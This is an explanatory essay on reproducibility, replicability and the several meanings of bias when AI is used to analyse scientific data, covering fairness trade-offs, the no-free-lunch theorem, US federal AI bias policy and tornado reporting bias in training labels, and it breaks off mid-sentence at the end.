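# Bias, Reproducibility and Replicability When AI Analyses Scientific Data

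## What reproducibility, replicability and bias mean

Scientists increasingly use artificial intelligence for parts of their data analysis. An AI system may estimate from an X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia, sort thousands of survey answers into categories, or take a dataset and a research question and carry out the whole analysis. The result's credibility depends partly on whether someone who repeats the work gets the same result. It also depends on bias, which in its most general sense is an error in the same direction each time. These are separate properties, because a biased analysis can give the same wrong result every time it is repeated.

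Researchers use AI to analyse scientific data in three main ways. A trained predictor, such as the pneumonia model, learns from past cases with known answers and then estimates the answers for new cases. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers use language models to label data, such as news articles or interview transcripts, with categories that a trained person would otherwise have assigned. An AI analyst is a language model that runs code and decides how to analyse a dataset, including which records to drop, which variables to include and which statistical test to use. A predictor's errors come from what it learned, a labelling model's errors enter the data before the analysis starts, and an AI analyst can choose the wrong method even when the data are sound.

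### The National Academies' definitions

The US Congress directed the National Science Foundation to commission a study of whether scientific results hold up when others repeat the work. The outcome was the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which gives definitions meant to apply in every field:

- **Reproducibility** is getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis.
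- **Replicability** is getting consistent results from separate studies of the same scientific question, each with data of its own.
- **Generalisability** is the extent to which a study's results apply in other contexts or populations.

The committee used four questions to separate reproducibility from replicability. Can another researcher see the data and analysis clearly enough to check them? When checked, do they support the result? Can a new study find the same result in the same setting? Can it find the result in a wider range of settings? Reproducibility covers the first two questions, which another researcher can answer without creating new data. The last two require a new study.

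If the original researchers share their data and code, a second researcher should in many cases get exactly the same numbers. The National Academies accept agreement within a range for nondeterministic computations, in which the same input can give different outputs.

Replication is more a matter of degree. The National Academies suggest comparing how close the two average results are, how similar their spread is, and how likely both sets of values are to have come from the same distribution. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose one laboratory measures 10.00 with a standard error of 0.01 and another measures 10.05 with the same standard error. The figures are very close, but the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Measurements of 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 2, are much further apart but compatible. For the same reason,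 the National Academies reject the common practice of accepting a replication only when both studies reach statistical significance.

### Same or new data, same or different analysis

The Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible research, arranges the possibilities in a grid.

| | Same data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same analysis** | Reproducible | Replicable |
| **Different analysis** | Robust | Generalisable |

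The grid adds robustness, which is getting consistent results from the same data under a different but defensible analysis. The analysis must be defensible because anyone can make a sound result disappear by analysing the data badly. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* likewise limits robustness to "justifiable alternative analyses". The handbook's example of a robustness check is running one pipeline written in R and another written in Python. That seems a fairly weak test. It can catch a software fault, but if both pipelines drop the same records and fit the same model, it doesn't test the choices that matter most.

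The right-hand column of the grid fits the National Academies' definitions less well than the left. In the grid, a replication applies the same analysis to different data. The National Academies allow a replication to use "the same or different methods and conditions of analysis", provided that it addresses the same question and collects its own data, so a study in either right-hand cell can count. (Their executive summary uses the phrase "similar methods", so they probably had fairly close repeats in mind.) If a team changes both the data and the method and gets a different answer, it cannot tell which change was responsible.

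Generalisability is even harder to define. The Turing Way warns that a new dataset and new software do not by themselves make a finding general. The National Academies emphasise a change in context or population. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes a case where such a change mattered. In 2018 Zech and colleagues tested models that detect pneumonia. On new patients from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data, the models scored up to 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At other hospitals they did significantly worse, which re-running the original test could not have revealed. The models had learned features of the hospital as well as of the disease, and could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.95% of the time.

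Researchers also classify robustness differently. The economists Dreber and Johannesson treat it as a type of reproducibility, since the data stay the same. A large project on the social and behavioural sciences, published in *Nature* in April 2026, kept the three terms separate, as the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* explains. Separate terms are more useful for AI, where re-running an analysis and varying it test quite different things.

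### Why the words are confused

Some fields swap the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable", partly for historical reasons. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford. From about 1990 Claerbout required doctoral students to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. The data were unique recordings of seismic waves, so the students seldom had to consider collecting them again. Epidemiologists did have to consider collecting new data. In 2006 Roger Peng and two co-authors used "replication" for independent studies with new data, and proposed reproducibility as an attainable minimum where a new study would be too slow or expensive.

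Laboratory scientists already had another convention. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook in which a student performs five titrations in quick succession with the same solutions and glassware. The spread of those five values measures "repeatability". If five people do the titrations in five laboratories with different equipment, the spread measures "reproducibility". The textbook relates the two by a formula:

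s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the spread within a laboratory, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total. A chemist's "reproducibility" therefore involves new measurements and is close to what the National Academies call replicability.

In a 2009 paper for a machine-learning workshop, Chris Drummond swapped the meanings that computational researchers had given to "reproducibility" and "replicability". Barba considers the swap arbitrary. Plesser thinks Drummond was bringing computing's terms into line with those of the experimental sciences, and agrees with his choice of words. But he rejects Drummond's argument that researchers should not focus on preserving code and data.

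The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, adopted the exchanged meanings in 2016 for the badges it attaches to papers. It based them on the international vocabulary of measurement, although Barba points out that this vocabulary does not define "replicability". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that, after discussions with the US National Information Standards Organization, its publications board voted to swap the two definitions to match the wider scientific community. Older papers kept their badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that another team obtained the result with the authors' own materials, while one from 2021 means that another team obtained it with materials it developed independently.

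Other fields have not settled on shared definitions. Economists and political scientists often use "replication" whether or not anyone collected new data, and the *American Journal of Political Science* calls the data and code behind a paper "replication files". As recently as 2025, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defined reproducibility as agreement with the results of replication studies, which is roughly the opposite of the National Academies' usage. The safest way to read any such claim is to ignore the label and check whether anyone collected new data.

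### A scheme made for AI research

The word "result" is also ambiguous. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) divides a result into an outcome, an analysis and an interpretation. In a machine-learning experiment, the outcome is the raw output, such as the label a model gives each test image. The analysis uses those labels to calculate an error rate or run a statistical test. The interpretation is the conclusion the researchers draw, for example that one algorithm is better than another.

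Gundersen defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation, and distinguishes three degrees of it. Gundersen illustrates them in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* with a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If the second team's model gives every picture the same label as the original, the experiment is outcome reproducible. If some labels differ but the same statistical test still favours the same algorithm, it is analysis reproducible. If the second team uses a different test and still reaches the same conclusion, it is interpretation reproducible.

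A separate label shows which materials the second team had: a written description only (R1), the description and code (R2), the description and data (R3), or all three (R4). "OR4" means that a team with all three got an identical outcome, and "IR1" means that a team with only the written description reached the same conclusion.

The scheme is useful for AI because training often involves randomness. Two runs of the same training code can produce models that classify a few pictures differently, and it would be odd to call the experiment a failure for that alone. But the weakest degree requires only that the interpretations match, so two teams could meet it by both concluding that a treatment works, even if one estimates three times the benefit of the other. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), which adopts Gundersen's definitions, acknowledges that matching the interpretation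 is often the less stringent requirement. Gundersen also uses "reproducibility" for studies with new data, so an R1 experiment may be a replication in the National Academies' sense.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much sharing code contributes to trust. Gundersen argues that a finding which survives new code and new data is more general than one which survives a re-run, and that having someone else run the same code on the same computer has little if any value. Desai and colleagues go further and generally rank an independent replication above a reproduction with the original materials. On the other side, the statistician David Donoho and colleagues, quoted by Barba, argue that if two independently written programs give different results, the only way to find out why is to compare their code and data in detail. Both points seem right to us as far as they go, since a successful replication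 from scratch is stronger evidence than a successful re-run, but a failed one is hard to interpret without the original code.

### Four meanings of bias

None of the checks above shows whether a result is true. The National Academies note that a second researcher who re-runs code with an undetected error may get the same wrong result. Describing such errors requires the word "bias", which has at least four meanings in this area.

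**Statistical bias** is the gap between what an estimator gives on average and the true value of the quantity it estimates. An estimator is any rule for turning data into an estimate, such as "take the average". In symbols:

Bias = E[estimate] − true value

E[estimate] is the average the rule would give over many repetitions of the study. A single estimate can miss because of bad luck, which is variance, or because the rule leans to one side, which is bias. The two combine in a standard identity:

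average squared error = bias² + variance

Collecting more data usually reduces variance but may not reduce bias at all. The National Academies describe an archery target with three arrows close together in an outer ring. The archer is precise but inaccurate, and someone who could not see the bull's-eye could not detect the inaccuracy.

**Inductive bias** is the set of assumptions by which a learning system prefers one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a system sees the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rule "double the input" fits these examples and predicts 8 for the input 4. The rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them, but predicts 14. The data favour neither rule, so a system that answers 8 must already have had a preference for simple lines. This preference is not in itself an error, and it may be a very good preference to have.

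**Data bias** is a systematic difference between the recorded data and the part of the world they are assumed to represent. Public discussion has focused on sex and race, but Gundersen cites a more mundane example from Torralba and Efros, in which a system fails to recognise coffee mugs because their handles point in an unfamiliar direction. A model can fit its dataset accurately and still be wrong about mugs in general.

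The fourth meaning is **bias from selective analysis and reporting**, which arises when an analyst lets the results guide the choice among defensible analyses. Researchers must decide how to treat outliers, which variables to adjust for and how to define the outcome. Seven such decisions with two options each give 128 possible analyses. This analytic flexibility is unavoidable, and the National Academies observe that even reasonable decisions about cleaning data can alter a study's results.

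P-hacking, the best-known form, is trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and many fields treat a value below 0.05 as significant. If there is no real effect, one test has a 5% chance of reaching significance. With twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

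Selecting which estimate to report also creates statistical bias, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a researcher has twenty independent, unbiased estimates of an effect whose true size is zero, each normally distributed with a standard error of 1. If the researcher always reports the largest, the reported figure will average about 1.87. Gundersen describes machine learning researchers who train a model several times with different random settings and choose the run that suits them, or who report only the datasets that show the result they want. The published script may then reproduce the reported result perfectly, because it contains only the chosen analysis. Reasonable alternative analyses or new data are much more likely to expose the problem than rerunning the script.

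### A scale that reads 2 kg heavy

A bathroom scale can be consistent without being correct. Suppose it adds 2 kg to every reading, along with a little random variation. A person who weighs 70 kg gets readings that average 72 kg, so the statistical bias is 72 − 70 = 2 kg. The readings are too high by about the same amount every time, for every user.

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the error? |
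|---|---|---|
| Re-run the calculation on the saved readings (reproducibility) | 72 kg | No |
| Use the median instead of the mean (robustness) | About 72 kg | No |
| Have another team take new readings on the same scale (replicability) | About 72 kg | No |
| Take new readings on an accurate scale (replicability) | About 70 kg | It reveals a disagreement, but not which scale is wrong |
| Put a certified 20 kg weight on the scale (calibration) | About 22 kg | Yes |

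More readings make the result more misleading, because they narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. If single readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.05 kg. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 71.9 to 72.1 kg, which excludes the true value.

The two replications in the table differ only in whether the new study shares the old study's source of error. So when both teams rely on the same instrument, database or AI model, a successful replication is weaker evidence than it may appear.

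How much the error matters depends on the question. If the person loses 3 kg, the scale reads 72 and then 69, and the estimated loss is correct because the extra 2 kg cancels out. If researchers weigh one group on this scale and a comparison group on an accurate one, they will find a 2 kg difference even if the groups have the same average weight.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A predictor that learns body weight from this scale's records will predict about 2 kg too high, but it will appear accurate when tested on further records from the same scale. A language model that regularly mistakes sarcasm for praise can give the same wrong labels on every run. For labelling, the nearest thing to a certified weight is a set of reference labels that trained people assign to a sample of the data, though people make mistakes too. An AI analyst is harder to calibrate, because in most real studies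 nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers can partly get around this by simulating a dataset with an effect of known size and checking whether the analyst recovers it.

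## Why no learning system is free of every kind of bias

With a certified weight, the owner of the bathroom scale can find its 2 kg error and subtract it from every reading. Similar checks cannot rid an AI system of every kind of bias, because a system that learns from examples needs inductive bias to make any prediction about cases it has not seen. Some statistical bias can also make its estimates more accurate, and several reasonable definitions of an unbiased prediction contradict each other.

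### A learner with no assumptions cannot generalise

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the basic argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By "bias" he meant inductive bias. A learner without it keeps every rule that fits its examples and labels each new case by a majority vote among those rules. For every rule that gives a new case one label, another gives it the opposite label and agrees with the first on all other cases. The vote is therefore always a tie, so the learner can label only the cases it has already seen.

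Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a learner that must predict which bowls of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible bowls and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. If the learner has tried six and disliked them all, four labellings still fit.

| True labels of the two untried bowls | Errors if the learner predicts "not tasty" twice | Errors if the learner predicts "tasty" twice |
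|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Most people would sensibly expect the last two bowls to be bad as well, but this does not follow from the six tastings unless we also assume that similar bowls taste similar. Mitchell thought learners should have such assumptions and could base them on knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training data came from, or a preference for simple rules.

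### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a more general result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It gives equal weight to every possible relation between inputs and labels. With two possible labels, every learning algorithm then has the same expected error on cases outside its training set:

E[error on unseen cases] = 1/2

Under Wolpert's average, sensible and absurd algorithms alike do no better than guessing. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly hold back part of the data, test candidate models on it and keep the model that does best. "Anti-cross-validation", which would keep the worst model, does equally well under this average.

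The result depends heavily on the averaging. Rao and two co-authors pointed out in 1995 that equal weighting describes a universe where the label of each unseen case is a coin toss, whatever the learner has already observed. This assumption makes learning impossible, so no algorithm can beat another. Wolpert himself denied that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. He claimed that anyone who thinks an algorithm suits the real world needs a justification, which pure reasoning cannot supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified the uniform average either, and we find this persuasive.

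*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers another reply, arguing that the problems people care about share significant structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks match it well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a mathematical version, in which simpler relations get more weight and some algorithms therefore do better than others on average. However, the algorithms it recommends for all structured problems are computable only in the limit, so nobody can run them exactly.

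A weaker theorem does not require averaging over problems. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's statement of it, every algorithm whose only input is data does badly on some problem that another such algorithm learns well. In a standard textbook version, the sample covers at most half of the possible cases. Every algorithm then has an expected error of at least a quarter on some problem where another algorithm would make no errors.

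An assumption that works in one scientific field may mislead in another. A model biased towards smooth curves may predict seasonal temperatures well but blur the sudden change in density when water freezes. Testing on held-out data helps, though *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that scientists' preference for cross-validation must itself correspond to a bias towards some relations over others.

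Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the researcher chooses, such as all straight lines. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that learning theory can justify such a method by showing that it does well relative to that set. The inductive bias remains, but the researcher has chosen it openly and can report it.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

If the chosen assumptions are not quite right, the model's predictions will usually have statistical bias too. Suppose an outcome y equals f(x) plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A researcher trains the same kind of model on many different samples and gets a slightly different prediction g(x) each time. For new outcomes, the identity "average squared error = bias² + variance" gains a third term, for the noise:

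E[(y − g(x))²] = (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + Var(g(x)) + σ²

No model can remove the last term, the noise. The formula comes from splitting the error into three parts: the noise, the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the sampling variation, which is the gap between the average prediction and this particular one. Squaring the sum and averaging it makes the cross-products vanish, because the noise and the sampling variation are independent and each averages zero.

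A method can reduce its total error by adding some bias if this lowers the variance by a larger amount. Suppose a small trial gives an unbiased estimate of a treatment effect. The true effect is 2 and the standard error is also 2, so the average squared error is 2² = 4. Halving every estimate lowers the average estimate to 1, a bias of −1, and lowers the standard error to 1. The average squared error is then (−1)² + 1² = 2, half what it was.

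But if the true effect is 6, halving gives a bias of −3 and an average squared error of 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 4 for the unbiased estimate. Halving reduces the average squared error only when the true effect is between about −3.5 and 3.5. A researcher who halves the estimate is assuming that effects are small, and that assumption is an inductive bias. Many machine-learning methods build in a similar assumption through regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so pulls them towards zero.

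Accepting some bias can sometimes reduce average error. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein studied how to estimate three or more averages at once from normally distributed data with the same known variance. They found a rule that shrinks the estimates and has a lower expected total squared error than the unbiased averages, whatever the true values are, although individual estimates may still get worse.

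As a rule of thumb, larger models have less bias and more variance, but variance need not keep growing with model size. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that test error can rise as a model grows and then fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly. The bias-variance decomposition still holds in such cases.

Whether a biased estimate is worth having also depends on its use. Suppose 100 independent trials of the same treatment, whose true effect is 2, all report halved estimates, and another researcher averages them. Averaging cuts the variance to 0.01 but leaves the bias at −1, so the expected squared error is 1.01. Without halving, it would be 4/100 = 0.04. Halving therefore makes the expected squared error of the pooled result about 25 times larger, even though it halves that of a single trial.

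### One diagnostic model, two populations

So far the only target has been the true value. When a model is used on more than one group, people may also want it to treat the groups equally, and they can define equal treatment in several ways.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating implied about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the two kinds of equality cannot both hold when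 these rates differ.

The argument applies to any yes-or-no prediction. For a model that diagnoses a disease, it involves four quantities:

- **Prevalence** (p) is the share of people who have the disease.
- **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people flagged by the model who have the disease.
- **False negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people with the disease whom the model misses.
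- **False positive rate** (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom the model flags.

Among N people, the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of healthy people, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a model has the same PPV and FNR in two populations but prevalence differs, its false positive rates must also differ, unless it makes no false positives. Suppose a hospital uses the model on 1,000 people from each of two populations, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

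| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A positive result is equally reliable in both populations, yet a healthy person in A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in B. The developers could try to lower A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but the identity implies that the model would then detect only 20% of A's sick people. They could instead allow a false positive rate of 0.2 in both populations and keep the FNR at 0.2. Population B would then have 160 false alarms and 160 correct flags, so a positive result there would be correct only half the time.

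Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions, the first of which is that scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the disease. The other two are that healthy people should have the same average score in each group, and so should sick people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the predictions are perfect.

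Improving predictions can still narrow the gap in false positive rates, despite both results. If the PPV rises to 0.95 and the FNR falls to 0.05, the false positive rates become 0.05 and 0.0125. The ratio is still four to one, but the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4.

The choice between these conditions also affects research findings. Suppose an epidemiologist uses the share of people flagged to estimate prevalence. The model in the table flags 50% of A and 20% of B, which match the true figures because false alarms and missed cases cancel out. The version with equal error rates flags 50% of A and 32% of B. Equalising the error rates would therefore introduce a statistical bias, shrinking the estimated difference between the populations from 30 points to 18, unless the epidemiologist used the known error rates to correct it.

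### Why an error threshold needs a value judgement

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner had already made a broader argument in 1953, which applies even when there is only one group. He argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk".

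For a predictor, the judgement can take the form of a number. Let a missed case be k times as bad as a false alarm. If a person has the disease with probability q, the expected cost of not flagging is kq and the expected cost of flagging is 1 − q. Flagging is therefore better when:

q > 1/(1 + k)

Chouldechova cites estimates of k for reoffending that range from 2.6 to more than 15. A k of 2.6 implies a threshold of about 0.28, and a k of 15 implies one of about 0.06. More data on defendants would improve the estimates of q, but would not settle how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not.

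Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to whoever has to act. The same finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, as when one batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, so no single threshold could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence means accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence.

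Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe their evidence. In her example, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. Researchers had to decide how to classify the borderline slides before they could calculate a probability.

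Jeffrey's advice suits AI predictors, since many already produce a probability, which a researcher can publish without applying a threshold. But Douglas's objection still applies, because the probability depends on the training labels. If the doctors who labelled a set of X-rays counted every faint shadow as pneumonia, the model's probabilities will be higher than if they had counted only clear cases. Publishing the labelling rule alongside the probabilities would help.

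### The illusion of objectivity

Such judgements are hidden by the time a model produces a number, so the number can look more neutral than it is. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett called this an "illusion of objectivity" in *Nature* in 2024. Scientists under this illusion believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it actually reflects those of its developers and training data. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly warns that turning ambiguous human matters into numbers removes context and contributes to a "fallacy of objectivity".

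There is good evidence that models can have a standpoint. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to US opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the US public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Those models are now old, and newer ones may lean differently. There is less evidence on how many scientists are under the illusion. Messeri and Crockett's article is a conceptual argument and does not measure how common the belief is.

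AI can also remove some biases that people have. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally severe by the usual standard. When Pierson and colleagues studied this gap in 2021, radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of it. A model trained to predict patients' own reports of pain from the same images accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained relevant signs that the standard grades missed. The choice of target mattered because a model trained to copy the radiologists' grades would probably have learned to miss the same signs.

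A 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The results came from a simulation, for which they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

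A model's biases may also be easier to correct than a person's. Schwartz and colleagues note that human biases are usually unconscious, and that being aware of them does not ensure that people can control them. A developer can run a model on thousands of altered images, measure how its answers change and retrain it. But a hundred laboratories that use the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of a hundred radiologists differ somewhat and partly cancel out. The evidence therefore supports comparing a particular model with the human judgement it would replace, but not a general presumption in favour of either.

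### What official texts mean by "unbiased"

In voluntary guidance published by NIST, Schwartz and colleagues divide AI bias into human bias, statistical and computational bias, and systemic bias, which comes from institutions' rules and practices. They state that the risk of bias cannot be reduced to zero.

They also describe the legal meaning of bias in the United States, where impermissible bias can be treating someone less favourably because of a trait such as race, or applying a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. In employment, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the flags in the diagnostic example were job offers, the rates of 20% and 50% would give a ratio of 0.4 and fail this test, even though a flag is equally reliable in both populations.

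A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), uses a much narrower meaning of bias. It covers language models that federal agencies buy. That December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance that quotes the order's two principles (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

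The principles do not mention error rates in different groups or set a numerical tolerance. Under Vought's guidance, agencies must request documents such as a model card, which summarises a model's training, risks and test scores. They may also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no passing score, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff how to apply it.

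The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, has changed the wording of its AI contract clause several times. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that in the March 2026 draft the GSA asked contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles. The June draft required them to "ensure" it. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final text mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. The government may still test models for bias, and contractors must report changes that materially increase biased output within seven days. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026),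 the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow.

"Reasonable efforts" seems a more realistic standard than "ensure", since no contractor could guarantee a model without bias. But compliance is not evidence that a model is suitable for measurement, because a politically neutral model could still overestimate the prevalence of a disease.

### A small, measured bias relative to a stated target

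A researcher can more usefully ask for a small, measured bias relative to a stated target, and should specify the quantity, the population and the largest acceptable error. For the diagnostic model, the researcher might ask that the share of adults flagged in population B be within 2 percentage points of the true prevalence.

To check this, specialists could assess a random sample of people from population B without seeing the model's answers. The estimated bias is the share of people the model flags minus the share the specialists diagnose with the condition. If the specialists are right, the model is wrong about 8% of people in B, with 4% false alarms and 4% missed cases. The true bias is then zero, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.08/n) for a sample of n people.

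With 1,000 people, the 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the estimate. An estimate close to zero would just support the claim. The researcher would need about 3,100 people to narrow the interval to 1 point either side. No sample could show that the bias is exactly zero.

The answer would apply only to the stated target. This model has no bias in its estimate of B's prevalence, but it misses a fifth of the people who are ill, so a doctor who wanted to rule out the disease would need a different check. The specialists' diagnoses may also contain errors. If the hospital's patients change, or the developer updates the model, the researcher will have to measure the bias again.

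## How bias in scientific records passes into a model

Few scientific datasets are random samples. People report the storms they see, laboratories measure catalysts with the equipment they have, and biologists sequence the organisms that interest them. A model trained on such records learns the habits of the record-keepers along with facts about the world, and usually cannot separate the two.

### From observation to prediction

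McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences*, adapted the NIST scheme of Schwartz and colleagues and made data bias a category of its own. They use four categories:

- **Systemic and structural bias** comes from history, society and the rules or customs of institutions.
- **Human bias** comes from the mental shortcuts of people who build and use models, for example when they have too much information to weigh or see patterns in sparse data.
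- **Data bias** comes from selecting, interpreting and processing data, and from physical limits on what instruments can observe.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from the choice of model, the way developers test it and the way people use it.

These biases can enter at any step between the event and the prediction, and they can compound.

| Step | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| What gets observed | Radar beams are straight and the Earth is curved, so a distant radar misses weather near the ground | Data (physics) |
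| How people measure it | US forecasters have declared new tropical cyclones more often in daylight, when they have visible satellite images | Systemic (institutional) |
| What they keep | Agencies deleted old forecasts to save storage | Systemic (institutional) |
| What the model learns | A model trained on Atlantic cyclones would not perform well worldwide | Data (selection) |
| How the error looks in use | A model that never predicts a 1-in-100 event is 99% accurate | Statistical (validation) |

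Developers sometimes add a bias while trying to improve a model. If 1% of storms produce a tornado, they may resample the training data until half the examples are tornadoes. McGovern and colleagues warn that the model may then predict far too many tornadoes. Resampling from 1:99 to 1:1 multiplies the odds of a tornado by 99, so a storm with a true risk of 5% gets a predicted risk of about 84%. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 reverses this, but only if the original 1% was correct.

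### Tornado reports follow the population

The recorded number of tornadoes is probably too low, because someone has to notice a tornado or its damage before it enters the record. In *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019), Potvin, Broyles and colleagues estimated that people reported over 90% of the tornadoes within 5 km of a US city of more than 100,000 people. At 20 to 25 km the figure was below 70%, and across the central United States from 1975 to 2016 it was about 45%. Population density explained the differences in reporting better than road density, terrain or distance from a city.

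The record also understates how strong rural tornadoes are. Surveyors rate a tornado by the damage it does, and open country has little to damage. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues later estimated, in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (2022), that the region has about 1,544 tornadoes a year, compared with 680 in the record. For tornadoes capable of damage rated 2 or higher on the Fujita scale, which runs from 0 to 5, they estimated 329 a year, compared with 111 in the record. Reporting has improved as the population has grown and the government has installed better radar, so the recorded number can rise even when the actual number does not. Potvin and colleagues estimated that the actual number changed little between 1975 and 2018.

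Bias in scientific records can pass into a model when the records become training labels. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues, 2024) describes 203,133 radar samples, of which about 6.8% come from confirmed tornadoes. Roughly a third of the others come from storms for which forecasters issued a tornado warning but nobody confirmed a tornado. The dataset labels these "non-tornadic". This is a sensible way to include near misses, but a tornado that crossed empty farmland unseen would presumably get the same label. A model would then learn to associate that tornado's radar signature with the absence of a tornado.

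In simplified form, a model trained on reports learns this product:

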